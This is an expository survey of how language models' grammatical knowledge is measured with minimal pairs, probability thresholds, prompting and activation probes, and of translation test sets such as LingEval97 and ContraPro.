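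Minimal-pair tests nevertheless treat a higher probability as a sign of grammatical knowledge. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, work out when this is justified. Much of their paper responds to linguists and psychologists who think it isn't justified.

### A model of messages and errors

Hu and colleagues start from how text comes about. A writer has a message $m$ in mind and puts it into words, either following the rules of the language ($g=1$) or making an error ($g=0$). The probability of a particular sentence $s$ is then a sum over all the messages that could have led to it, with or without an error:

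$$P(s)=\sum_{m,\,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

$P(m)$ is the probability that someone wants to express the message. $P(g\mid m)$ is the probability that they get the grammar right or wrong, and $P(s\mid m,g)$ is the probability that they then produce this sentence.

To apply the formula to minimal pairs, Hu and colleagues assume for simplicity that each message has exactly one correct wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. They also assume that a writer makes an error with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and each further error with the same probability, and that there are $K$ possible errors at each step. A sentence that is $d$ errors away from the correct wording of a message $m$ therefore gets a probability of about $(\varepsilon/K)^d\,P(m)$ from that message.

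Take a right sentence $a$ that expresses $m$. Nearly all of its probability comes from people who meant $m$ and made no error. A little comes from people who meant something else and slipped, which is usually small enough to ignore:

$$P(a)\approx P(m)$$

The wrong sentence $u$ is not the correct wording of any message, so it arises only through errors. If its likeliest source is a single error in expressing $m$, then

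$$P(u)\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,P(m)$$

The surprisal difference of the pair is therefore

$$\Delta=S(u)-S(a)\approx\log\frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

The two sentences in a minimal pair express the same message, so the message's probability cancels when they are compared, and the difference depends only on how probable the error is. If writers make an error in one sentence out of a hundred, and there are ten equally likely errors, the wrong sentence is about a thousand times less probable than the right one, a difference of about 10 bits. This holds however strange the message is, so odd sentences such as BLiMP's "Sam ran around some glaciers" are no problem in principle.

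All of this describes text written by people, and it applies to a language model only as far as the model has learned the probabilities of such text.

### One moon, several moons and Cordelia

Hu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the eight sentences formed by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. GPT-2 assigns these three a lower average surprisal than the other five, but it assigns a higher surprisal to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge". Earth has only one moon, so people rarely want to say that several moons emerge, and this raises the surprisal more than the grammatical error does.

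For example, suppose the message about one moon has a surprisal of 20 bits, the message about several moons has 35 bits, and an error adds 10 bits.

| Sentence | Likeliest origin | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | one moon, no error | 20 |
| The moon emerge | one moon, one error | 30 |
| The moons emerge | several moons, no error | 35 |
| The moons emerges | one moon, one error | 30 |

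Even assuming perfect knowledge of the grammar, "The moon emerge" has a surprisal 5 bits lower than "The moons emerge". Hu and colleagues count these sentences as a minimal pair because they are one error apart. However, they fit the definition poorly, because it requires that the wrong sentence almost certainly express the same message as the right one, and "The moon emerge" is more likely a mistaken version of a sentence about one moon.

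The last row is more troubling because "The moons emerge" and "The moons emerges" look like an ordinary agreement pair, yet the wrong sentence again gets the higher probability. The wrong sentence is also one error away from "The moon emerges", which is much more common. Hu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the messages surrounding the wrong sentence have about the same probability relative to the intended message in every pair, but a benchmark can violate that assumption without anyone noticing.

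Another of their examples involves names. A model should assign a higher probability to "He went to the store" than to "Cordelia went to the store", since both are correct and few people are called Cordelia. If "herself" is added to both, only "Cordelia went to the store herself" is correct, but "He went to the store herself" may still be more probable because "he" is so much more common than "Cordelia". A model that gives the incorrect sentence a higher probability may therefore still have learned the rule. Comparing "He went to the store himself" with "He went to the store herself" would be a fairer test.

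Translation pairs such as "The movie starts at 7" and "The movie starts at 8" deliberately differ in message, so the message's effect on probability doesn't cancel out when the two sentences are compared.

### Three predictions, tested on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derive three predictions from the theory and test them on existing collections of English and Chinese minimal pairs. The largest English collections are BLiMP and SCaMP, and SCaMP has a plausible and an implausible version. They score the English sentences with GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B, and the Chinese sentences with a Chinese GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on Chinese.

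Hu and colleagues first predict that the log-probabilities of the right and wrong sentences will rise and fall together from pair to pair, because both depend on the same message. If probability reflected grammaticality alone, all wrong sentences would have a probability near zero. They also expect the correlation to weaken when the two sentences differ more in meaning. They used a separate network to turn the sentences into vectors, measured the difference in meaning as the distance between the vectors, and sorted the pairs into ten groups by that distance.

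Both parts of the prediction largely held in both languages. But the strong correlation only weakly supports the theory. The two sentences of a pair have nearly the same length and share almost all their words, so a model that only counted word frequencies would probably produce one too. Hu and colleagues did not compare their results with such a model.

The second prediction is that when people rate the sentences of a pair separately, the difference between the two sentences' ratings should correlate with the difference in their log-probabilities. The English pairs came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook, and native speakers had rated each sentence on a seven-point scale. In some of the published pairs, the two sentences had little in common. One pair matched a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged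 an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore dropped the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most in spelling.

The differences were correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation generally weakened as the sentences in a pair differed more in meaning, as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear weakening. Hu and colleagues suggest that the English pairs vary more in meaning, that Chinese ratings may reflect slightly different factors, or that the Chinese vectors are less accurate. The Chinese collection also has only 213 pairs, so each of the ten groups contained at most about 21, too few for a reliable correlation.

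### Good at pairs, poor at sorting

The third prediction is that probability may separate right and wrong sentences poorly once they are no longer in pairs. Hu and colleagues pooled all the sentences in each dataset and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

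The five scores tested were total log-probability, average log-probability per token, SLOR, and two that compare a sentence's probability with that of a random string of words. SLOR, which Popa and colleagues used for Romanian, adjusts for word frequency as well as length. None of the scores exceeded an AUC of 0.75, though the average and SLOR did best. On the same English minimal pairs, the models were right about 80% of the time.

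An invented set of three pairs shows how both can be true.

| Pair | Right sentence (bits) | Wrong sentence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 20 | 30 |
| Less common message | 35 | 45 |
| Rare message | 50 | 60 |

The right sentence has the higher probability in every pair, so pair accuracy is 100%. But if each right sentence is compared with every wrong sentence in the table, it has the higher probability in only six of the nine comparisons, for an AUC of 0.67. A single probability cut-off classifies at most four of the six sentences correctly.

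How well probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences depends on how much an error raises surprisal compared with how much surprisal varies between messages. In a pool made entirely of minimal pairs, if message surprisals followed a bell curve, an AUC of 0.75 would mean that an error raises surprisal by slightly less than one standard deviation. Better scores reduce the variation between messages, for example by removing the effect of length, but they cannot remove the difference in probability between common and rare messages.

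Sentence length alone guarantees some overlap between the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Sentences can be arbitrarily long, and their probability approaches zero as they get longer. So for any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences are less probable.

The theory explains the 80% accuracy less well. With perfectly matched pairs, a model that had learned the grammar should be right nearly every time. The model got about one pair in five wrong, either because the messages differed or because it had not learned the rule. Distinguishing these explanations requires an independent measure of the messages.

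### The missing threshold

Critics had pointed to the poor separation before Hu and colleagues published their theory, but drew the opposite conclusion. The dispute began in 2023, when Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatical and found that the models did much worse than people. Jennifer Hu and others replied that models performed at or near the maximum when the same sentences were compared in pairs by probability.

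Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, object that minimal-pair tests hold people and models to different standards. People can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. In their view, grammaticality isn't relative, since a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't. If probability tracked grammaticality, sentences below some level of surprisal should be grammatical and those above it ungrammatical.

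Leivada and colleagues looked for a probability threshold that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using the probabilities that Hu's group collected. The best possible threshold classified 60% of sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for another. When Dentella's group asked the same two models directly, the models scored 59% and 56%. Leivada and colleagues then repeated the search with 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, on the 2023 sentences and on BLiMP, and accuracy ranged from 55% to 61%. They argue that even the need for matched pairs counts against the models, because people can judge a sentence without one.

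The 2026 theory answers part of this objection well. It shows that no threshold should exist even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly, so its absence is not evidence of ignorance. Hu and colleagues add that a fair test has to suit what is being tested. But this reply defends a narrower claim, that probability can detect whether a model is sensitive to a grammatical contrast. It leaves open whether the model can recognise a single sentence as wrong, as people can.

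The critics also attribute the models' success on minimal pairs to well-formed sentences being more common in the training text. Hu and colleagues would agree that they are more common, since their theory depends on it. The question is whether a model has learned more than which sentences are common. It can't be relying on having seen the exact sentences, since average accuracy fell only slightly when White and Arase filled BLiMP's templates with very rare words.

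A later experiment by the critics varied the kind of error. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, took 50 ordinary sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending in four ways:

- a less frequent ending ("cold beer")
- a pragmatically odd one ("cold tears")
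- a semantically odd one ("cold laptops")
- an ungrammatical one ("water cold")

They reasoned that if probability measured grammar, the reversed word order should raise surprisal the most. In eight models with up to 32 billion parameters, the semantically odd endings consistently raised surprisal more than the reversed word order did, and the pragmatically odd ones raised it by a similar amount.

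This result is unsurprising under Hu and colleagues' theory. People rarely want to say that John craves a glass of cold laptops, and a message that rare can lower a sentence's probability more than a grammatical error does. The experiment does show how much the evidence from a pair test depends on the design of the pairs, because a positive surprisal difference looks the same whatever caused it. Leivada and her co-authors compare it to a look of disgust, from which you can conclude that a dish is too salty only if the cook has varied nothing but the salt.

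### Rules that solve BLiMP without grammar

Even when both sentences in a pair express the same message, a model might choose the right one for reasons other than grammar. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, tested this by writing a simple rule for each of BLiMP's 67 sets, using only cues such as the position of a word or whether a certain word occurs. In BLiMP's agreement pairs with an attractor, for example, the verb always agrees with the leftmost noun, so a rule can choose the right sentence by checking the verb against that noun, without identifying the subject.

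These rules averaged 84.35%, above GPT-2's 81.5%, and solved 14 of the 67 sets perfectly. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with a vocabulary suited to small models, they averaged 93.97%. One Zorro set can be solved just by choosing the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the".

This is a powerful objection to the benchmarks, but it shows less about the models. People wrote the rules for each set knowing what the right answers looked like, whereas a language model assigns probabilities without being told what is being tested. A fairer comparison is with a simple model trained on ordinary text, such as the 5-gram model, which scored far below GPT-2 on BLiMP. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues made a similar comparison with BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on transcripts of conversations with children. They trained two 5-gram models on the same transcripts, one on words and one on word classes.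 On about a third of BLiMP's sets, at least one of them beat BabyBERTa.

As an alternative to templates, they recommend LI-Adger, a collection of plausible example sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook. It has 519 sentence types, each with eight sentences that share a structure but differ in some words. On pairs from this collection, a model that used only three-word sequences and was scored with SLOR did about as well as the BabyBERTa models and nearly as well as a neural model trained on ten million words.

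The eight sentences of each type can also be used to test consistency, because a judgement that depends on structure should hardly change when only the words do. People's ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations within a type on average. The most consistent neural model varied by 0.451, and the others by 0.518 to 0.554. The three-word model was closest to people (0.331) when scored by log-probability but furthest from them (0.599) when scored by SLOR, so consistency alone doesn't reliably show knowledge of grammar either.

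Hu and colleagues reply that this study used pairs whose messages were not closely matched, which can make a model look worse than it is. The same reasoning applies to the inconsistency, since changing the words changes the message and therefore the probability. Neither point addresses the objection about simple rules. Matching the messages removes one alternative explanation, but a model that had learned "agree with the first noun" would still get BLiMP's attractor pairs right. In Hu and colleagues' formula, whatever is left after matching counts as grammar. Ruling out a shortcut requires pairs on which the shortcut and the rule give different answers.

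### Asking the model

An alternative to comparing probabilities is to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. Dentella's group did this in 2023 with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and gave the same task to 80 people. The models were less accurate than the people and tended to answer "yes" whether or not the sentence was grammatical. They also often changed their answer when asked again, while people's answers were largely stable.

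A model needs more than knowledge of grammar to answer whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues imagine a model trained on text that never includes the word "grammatical". It could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared models' answers to questions with direct measurements of probability and found that the answers were generally a poorer guide to what the models had learned. The answers also matched the probabilities less well the further the question departed from predicting the next word. They conclude that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks a rule.

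This assumes that models have knowledge of grammar that shows in their probabilities even when they can't answer questions about it. That was reasonable for the models of 2023, but a model can now do better when it answers questions than when its probabilities are compared, as Qwen2.5 72B did in White and Arase's tests.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) compared the two methods on 1,444 Ukrainian pairs and 19 open models of up to 12 billion parameters. The researchers showed each model both sentences, labelled A and B, and asked which followed the norms of standard Ukrainian. Then they swapped the sentences and asked again. A model that answers by content should choose the same sentence both times, and one that answers at random would do so about half the time. On average, the models chose the same sentence 24%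 of the time, and ten models did so less than 5% of the time because they almost always gave the same letter.

How often a model chose the same sentence depended on whether it had been trained to follow instructions. Base models, which lack this training, did so in at most 20% of pairs, and the only four models above 60% were all instruction-tuned. For three of these four, probability and prompting gave similar accuracy. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, was slightly more accurate by probability (77%) than by prompting (73%).

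Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that for the inconsistent models, accuracy by prompting mostly measures a preference for one letter. Their own numbers suggest otherwise. The base version of Gemma 3 12B scored 84.6% by prompting although it chose the same sentence only 19% of the time. To compute that score, they averaged the model's lean towards the right sentence over both orders:

$$\text{average lean}=\frac{(c+b)+(c-b)}{2}=c$$

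Here $b$ is the model's preference for the letter A and $c$ is the effect of the sentences themselves. A constant preference for A cancels out, so a model with only that preference would score about 50%. The sentences therefore influenced Gemma's probabilities, usually in the right direction, but too weakly to change the letter it gave, so asking once and looking only at the answer would not have shown the effect.

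Comparing probabilities also failed badly on the Ukrainian vocative, the form used to address people. For example, "Oleh, come in" should begin with *Olezhe* instead of the basic form *Oleh*. Averaged over all 19 models, accuracy was 95.1% on subject–verb agreement but 15.3% on the vocative. Part of the reason is that the vocative forms have slightly more tokens. Scoring by surprisal per token raised vocative accuracy to 32.3%, still well below chance.

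The theory of messages and errors assumes that people mostly write correctly. This assumption can fail for the Ukrainian pairs, which follow the official standard, because some of the forms the standard rejects are very common. The official phrase for "to raise a question" is *porushyty pytannia*, but *pidniaty pytannia*, modelled on Russian, is widespread even in newspapers. The multilingual models gave the official phrase a higher probability only 16% of the time, and models with additional training on Ukrainian did so 25% of the time. A model that gives the more common phrase a higher probability has learned accurately how people write.

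The vocative seems different. Lapa 12B, the base model with additional Ukrainian training, reached 56.0% by total surprisal and 95.0% per token, so a lack of Ukrainian training text probably explains much of the other models' failure.

### Reading the model's activations

Two studies from 2026 use a language model's activations instead of its answers or probabilities. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each token and then uses to derive probabilities for the next token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of a sentence from these activations, such as whether it is grammatical. A probe classifies one sentence at a time, so it can also address the critics' demand for a threshold.

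Wang and colleagues made their training data from 50,000 sentences, mostly from *The Wall Street Journal* and old books. To produce bad sentences, they inserted random words, deleted words or shuffled five neighbouring ones. For example, deleting two words turned "They allowed this country to be credible" into "They allowed to be credible". They trained probes on the last-token activations of six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, then tested the probes on benchmarks that were not in the training data. The table compares the probe with average log-probability per token for one of the models, Gemma 2 9B.

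| Test | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pair accuracy | 75% | 88% |
| Negative polarity items only | 71% | 91% |
| Extraction islands only | 65% | 78% |
| Ellipsis only | 82% | 74% |
| BLiMP, single sentences (AUC) | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Across the six models, the probes reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP, against 0.58 to 0.62 for probability. Their advantage was largest on polarity items, where probability does poorly, but they did worse than probability on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out a repeated word. They also did worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle". This would be expected if the probes respond to grammar more than to content.

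The probes, trained only on English, usually beat probability in other languages too. For Gemma 2 9B, the AUC on Swedish was 0.66 with probability and 0.83 with the probe. On the Dutch minimal pairs, however, probability was more accurate than the probes for all four models tested.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its activations lie on the grammatical side. They fitted the probe to LI-Adger sentences and tested it on BLiMP. It beat a probe fitted to shuffled labels by at least five points on 94% of the BLiMP sets for the best model, Qwen3 14B, and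 on 13% for the smallest.

Li and Kim's results are less favourable to probes than Wang's. When they compared the sentences of each pair, the probe ranged from 13.4 points worse than probability to 6.9 points better, with the larger models doing best. Li and Kim attribute the difference to using a simpler probe and the last layer of every model, whereas Wang and colleagues selected the layer that worked best on their own data. Some BLiMP sets favoured probes in nearly all models and others favoured probability, so each method detects things that the other misses.

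Li and Kim also checked whether their probe was just measuring probability. They fitted it to grammatical sentences with very low probability and ungrammatical ones with very high probability. A probe that had learned to recognise probable sentences would then be wrong most of the time. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Implausible content lowered accuracy by about one point on average. In another test, the signal appeared at the word where a sentence became ungrammatical but not at the word before.

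These results are the best evidence so far against the view that language models do not distinguish grammatical sentences from probable ones. They only partly meet the demand for a threshold, because in Li and Kim's five best models, the successful English probes classified about two thirds of single sentences correctly with a fixed cut-off. Neither study altered the activations to see whether the model's output changed, so it is unclear how much this information affects the words the models produce.

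## LingEval97: translation systems with similar BLEU scores and different errors

Translation researchers took up minimal pairs to help decide what units a translation system should split its text into. Most neural systems used byte-pair encoding (BPE), which keeps common words whole and cuts rare ones into pieces. In *A Character-Level Decoder without Explicit Segmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, Chung, Cho and Bengio (2016) built systems that write one character at a time, which outperformed word-piece systems on all four language pairs tested. A character system can spell a name it has never seen, but its sentences contain several times as many tokens, so it has to carry information, such as whether the subject was singular, over many more steps.

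Chung and colleagues argued that the output was still coherent because its BLEU score on long sentences was similar to that of a word-piece system. Sennrich (2017) objected in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* that BLEU counts short word sequences, so it is unsuitable for judging whether a whole sentence is grammatical. He built LingEval97, a test set of about 97,000 English–German pairs, to check grammaticality directly.

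### Building the pairs by rule

Sennrich took 22,191 English sentences and their human German translations from WMT test material. A program analysed the grammar of each German sentence, looked for places where it could introduce a single error, and wrote a copy with that error.

| Error type | English | Right | Wrong | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase agreement | of the American Congress | des amerikanischen Kongresses | der amerikanischen Kongresses | 21,813 |
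| Subject–verb agreement | … the plan will be approved | … der Plan verabschiedet wird | … der Plan verabschiedet werden | 35,105 |
| Separable verb particle | he is resting | er ruht sich aus | er ruht sich an | 2,450 |
| Negation | the timing is uncertain | das Timing ist unsicher | das Timing ist sicher | 26,803 |
| Unseen name | Mr. Ensign's office | Senator Ensigns Büro | Senator Enisgns Büro | 3,490 |

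The third row covers German verbs that split in two. *Ausruhen* ("to rest") becomes *ruht ... aus*, and many other words can come between the verb and its particle, *aus*. The program replaced the particle with one that never occurs with that verb in the training text. It also swapped two neighbouring letters in names that do not appear in the training text. It reversed negation in six ways, by adding or deleting *nicht* ("not"), by replacing *ein* ("a") with *kein* ("no") or *kein* with *ein*, and by adding or deleting the prefix *un-*. The remaining pairs test, among other things, the choice between the auxiliary verbs *haben* and *sein*.

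One reference translation can yield several pairs. Sennrich's *LingEval97* documentation gives the example *Die Prager Börse stürzt gegen Geschäftsschluss ins Minus* ("The Prague stock exchange plunges into the red towards the end of trading"). One altered copy replaces *Die* with *Der*, another uses the plural verb *stürzen*, and a third adds *nicht* ("not").

The program changed an article's gender only where case and number were unambiguous, because an accidental case error would be easier to detect from the neighbouring words. Mistakes in the grammatical analysis should have little effect on the subject–verb pairs. If the software picks the wrong noun as the subject, changing the verb's number still produces an error, but the recorded distance between subject and verb will be wrong.

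### Three systems within 0.7 BLEU points

Sennrich trained three systems on the same English–German data. The first uses word pieces for both input and output, with a German vocabulary of 91,000 units. The second takes word pieces as input and outputs characters, from a set of about 300. The third uses characters for both. He also tested the top-ranked system from WMT's 2016 competition, which uses word pieces, was trained on additional data and combines several models. All four systems scored the pairs by surprisal per token, where a token can be a single character.

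| System | BLEU, 2016 test set | Noun phrase | Subject–verb | Verb particle | Negation added | Negation dropped | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces to word pieces | 26.7 | 95.6 | 93.4 | 91.1 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| Word pieces to characters | 26.0 | 93.9 | 91.2 | 88.0 | 98.5 | 88.4 | 98.6 |
| Characters to characters | 26.2 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 86.7 | 98.5 | 89.3 | 98.3 |
| WMT 2016 winner | 34.2 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 96.4 |
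| Human ceiling | | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.0 |

The systems that write characters failed on 1.4% and 1.7% of the names, against 3.9% for the word-piece system. They also beat the WMT winner on names, although its BLEU score was about eight points higher. The word-piece system was better on agreement and verb particles, and its lead grew with the distance between the related words. When subject and verb were next to each other, the three systems scored 95.2%, 94.0% and 94.5%, in the order of the table. With more than 15 words between them, the scores were 90.7%, 85.2% and 82.3%. At that distance, the all-character system made almost twice as many errors as the word-piece system.

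The systems differed in more than their units of text. The word-piece system had an encoder, the part that reads the source, twice as large as those of the other two, and it trained for one week instead of two. Sennrich followed the settings that earlier papers had used for each type. The gap widens at longer distances, as one would expect if longer token sequences cause it, but the difference in encoder size may also have contributed.

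Later systems no longer showed the same trade-off. Libovický, Schmid and Fraser (2021), in *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?*, trained much larger English–German Transformer systems. On news text, the word-piece system scored 31.5 BLEU, and the systems that output characters scored between 27.8 and 29.1. On MorphEval, a test of word forms, the character systems were slightly ahead, with 91.3% to 91.5% against 90.6%. MorphEval's average covers many kinds of word form, so it does not show whether long-distance agreement had improved.

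### Why BLEU does not show the difference

BLEU compares runs of at most four words. If a subject comes 15 words before its verb, no run contains both, so BLEU doesn't measure whether they agree. A wrong verb ending lowers the score only because the word differs from the one in the reference, and a harmless synonym lowers it just as much. Suppose a 20-word output matches the reference except for one verb in the middle. The precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words are 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17, which gives a BLEU of 85.8 whether the verb is ungrammatical or a good synonym.

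Agreement over such distances is also rare. LingEval97 records a distance for 66,838 pairs, and only 844 of those distances are longer than 15 words. Extra errors on so few sentences hardly change a score that pools word sequences across a whole test set. A character-level system can also offset those errors with the additional matches it gets when it spells unfamiliar names correctly.

In *Why Self-Attention?* (2018), Tang, Müller and colleagues found a larger discrepancy with the same agreement pairs. They compared a recurrent network, which reads a sentence token by token, with a convolutional one, which combines neighbouring tokens in a window and builds wider context layer by layer. On the 2017 test set, the two had BLEU scores of 25.1 and 25.2. When more than ten words separated the subject and verb, the recurrent network chose the right form in 95.1% of pairs and the convolutional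 one in 84.9%. A Transformer did best on both measures, with 27.5 BLEU and 97.1% of pairs correct.

Tang and colleagues then widened the convolutional network's window from three tokens to seven. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.3%, while BLEU fell from 25.2 to 24.6. They attribute this to "the locality of BLEU", but also allow that the wider window may have made the network worse at something else, in which case the lower BLEU score would correctly reflect that loss.

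### Dropped negations

Sennrich suspected that metrics based on matching words underestimate negation errors more than any others, because one word or prefix can reverse the meaning of a sentence. All four of his systems were good at rejecting translations with an added negation and worse at rejecting those with a missing one. He calls dropped negation the most difficult error type, but in his main table this holds only for the WMT winner. The other three systems scored slightly lower on verb particles. However, all four scored lower on one kind of dropped negation, the missing prefix *un-* (78.8% to 88.4%), than on particles.

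The totals for added and dropped negations are not quite comparable, because *nicht* accounts for 72% of the dropped negations but only 6% of the added ones. On *nicht*, the word-piece system scored 94.8% when the program had added the word and 93.0% when the program had deleted it. For *kein*, the gap was much wider, with scores of 99.1% and 88.7%.

A model that prefers affirmative sentences regardless of the English source would produce this pattern. It would pass the pairs in which the wrong translation adds a negation and fail some of those in which the wrong translation omits one. Dividing surprisal by sentence length does not remove the problem, because deleting a word still lowers the average if that word was more surprising than the rest of the sentence.

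Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, also conclude that translation models are biased against negated sentences. Their Transformer scored between 93.2% and 99.8% on the six kinds of negation pair in LingEval97, and dropped negations were again harder than added ones. They also checked by hand the system's German translations of about 250 negated English sentences. It translated 95.7% of the negations correctly and left out 2.5%.

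One possible cause is the training data, since human translators often rephrase negations. Tang and colleagues found a negation word in the Chinese but none in the English in 16.8% of their Chinese–English training pairs. Such pairs could weaken the link between a negation in the source and one in the translation. The figure is rough because they used a short list of words to identify these pairs, and 30 of the 100 pairs they checked were misclassified. They did not test whether removing these pairs helps.

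Current systems rarely lose a negation in ordinary sentences. *Investigating the Linguistic Performance of Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Manakhimova, Macketanz and colleagues, WMT 2024) tested 21 English–German systems on a large set of specially chosen sentences. Negation was among the easiest of the 13 categories, and 14 systems translated every negation item correctly. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect results for six open language models with up to 12 billion parameters, in tests with English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Both studies evaluated translations that the systems generated.

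### "She" or "they"

Changing the number of a German verb usually makes the sentence ungrammatical, but not if the subject is *sie*, which can mean "she" or "they". *Sie hat gewonnen* ("she has won") and *sie haben gewonnen* ("they have won") are both grammatical, so only the English source sentence shows which one is right.

Sennrich therefore separated the 2,520 pairs of this kind from the other agreement pairs. His three systems scored 87% to 87.2% on them, and the WMT winner scored 90%. The same systems scored 91% to 97% on ordinary subject–verb agreement. The lower accuracy suggests that some of their success on ordinary agreement came from knowledge of German alone, without using the source.

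### How Sennrich estimated the human ceiling

An automatic rule sometimes produces an altered copy that is still correct, and sometimes the reference itself contains an error. To estimate how often this happens, Sennrich had a person try to pick the right sentence in 20 pairs per category on which his best system had failed. He counted undecidable pairs as failures, although a person who guessed would get about half of them right. One undecidable pair contained a German phrase for "the 20-year-old", and nothing in the sentence showed whether the person was a man or a woman.

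The ceilings in the table appear to be based on the assumption that a person would solve every pair the system solved. For dropped negation, the best system failed on 7.3% of the pairs. If the person could not solve four of the 20 sampled failures, a person would fail on about a fifth of that 7.3%, or 1.5% of all pairs, which gives the published ceiling of 98.5%. An estimate from 20 pairs is imprecise, but it shows that most of the systems' errors were real errors on pairs a person could solve. On subject–verb agreement, even the WMT winner was three points below the ceiling.

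### The Lewandowski example

A system can fail a pair without making the corresponding error in its own translation. Sennrich illustrates this with the all-character system's scores for three German versions of the sentence "Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities in the first half". The scores are surprisals per character, which he calls costs.

| Version | German | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Die besten Gelegenheiten in Hälfte eins hatte Robert Lewandowski. | 0.551 |
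| Altered copy | Die besten Gelegenheiten in Hälfte eins hatten Robert Lewandowski. | 0.507 |
| The system's own translation | Robert Lewandowski hatte in der ersten Hälfte die besten Möglichkeiten. | 0.046 |

The human translator put the object first, which German allows. Word for word, the reference reads "The best opportunities in half one had Robert Lewandowski". The subject is Lewandowski, so the verb should be the singular *hatte*, not the plural *hatten*. The system failed the pair because it gave the wrong sentence the lower surprisal, with a difference of 0.507 − 0.551 = −0.044. It probably did so because the plural noun *Gelegenheiten* comes before the verb, where the subject usually stands. The scoring rule did not cause the failure, since the wrong sentence also has the lower total surprisal, even though it is one letter longer.

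The system's own translation begins with Lewandowski and has the correct verb. Its negative log-probability per character is one twelfth of the reference's. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the system assigned its own sentence roughly a hundred trillion times the probability of the reference. The pair therefore compares two sentences that the system would almost never produce. This problem later led Vamvas and Sennrich to rebuild part of the test set from machine-generated translations.

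In another of Sennrich's examples, the same system gave a higher probability to a wrong plural verb than to the correct singular one in a clause about the Swedish football league, and its own translation also had a plural verb there. In a third example, its translation left out the verb "taught". That translation had no verb to check for agreement, but the pair test still gave a result.

Sennrich cautions that a model can pass a pair and still make the same type of error in its own translation, or fail the pair and still translate correctly. He adds that pair accuracy is unsuitable for measuring overall quality because each pair covers only one specific error.

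But he does not dismiss the Lewandowski pair as a false alarm, because some software needs reliable probabilities for sentences the model would not have chosen. For example, some programs complete a translation that a human translator has begun. If the translator typed *Die besten Gelegenheiten in Hälfte eins*, this system would probably continue with the wrong verb.

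## Pronouns across sentences: choosing the right word and producing it

A translator can decide nearly all the LingEval97 pairs from a single English sentence, but pronouns often require context from other sentences. German nouns are masculine, feminine or neuter, and a pronoun takes the gender of the noun it refers to, its antecedent. English "it" therefore becomes *er* for a masculine noun, *sie* for a feminine one and *es* for a neuter one. The sentence "It could get tangled in your hair" doesn't show which to use. If "it" refers to a bat mentioned in the previous sentence, the correct pronoun is *sie*, because *Fledermaus* ("bat") is feminine.

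Gender belongs to the German noun rather than to the thing it names, so the right pronoun can also depend on which noun the translator chose for the antecedent. *Car* can be translated as *das Auto*, which is neuter, or *der Wagen*, which is masculine.

A system that translates each sentence separately has to guess such pronouns, but they are too rare for wrong guesses to lower a corpus-level score such as BLEU or COMET much. In *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*, Wicks and Post (2023) searched WMT's English–German test sets from 2019 to 2022 and found 135 such pronouns in 6,454 lines, or about one word in a thousand if a line averages 20 words.

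### ContraPro: 12,000 uses of "it"

To measure this skill separately, Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, built a test set called ContraPro from film and television subtitles. They used software to find places where "it" corresponds to *er*, *sie* or *es* and to trace each pronoun back to its antecedent. They sampled 4,000 cases of each German pronoun and made two copies of each translation, replacing the pronoun with a different one of the other two in each copy. They also adjusted possessives such as *seine* ("his" or "its") to match, so that a system could not reject a copy just for its bad grammar.

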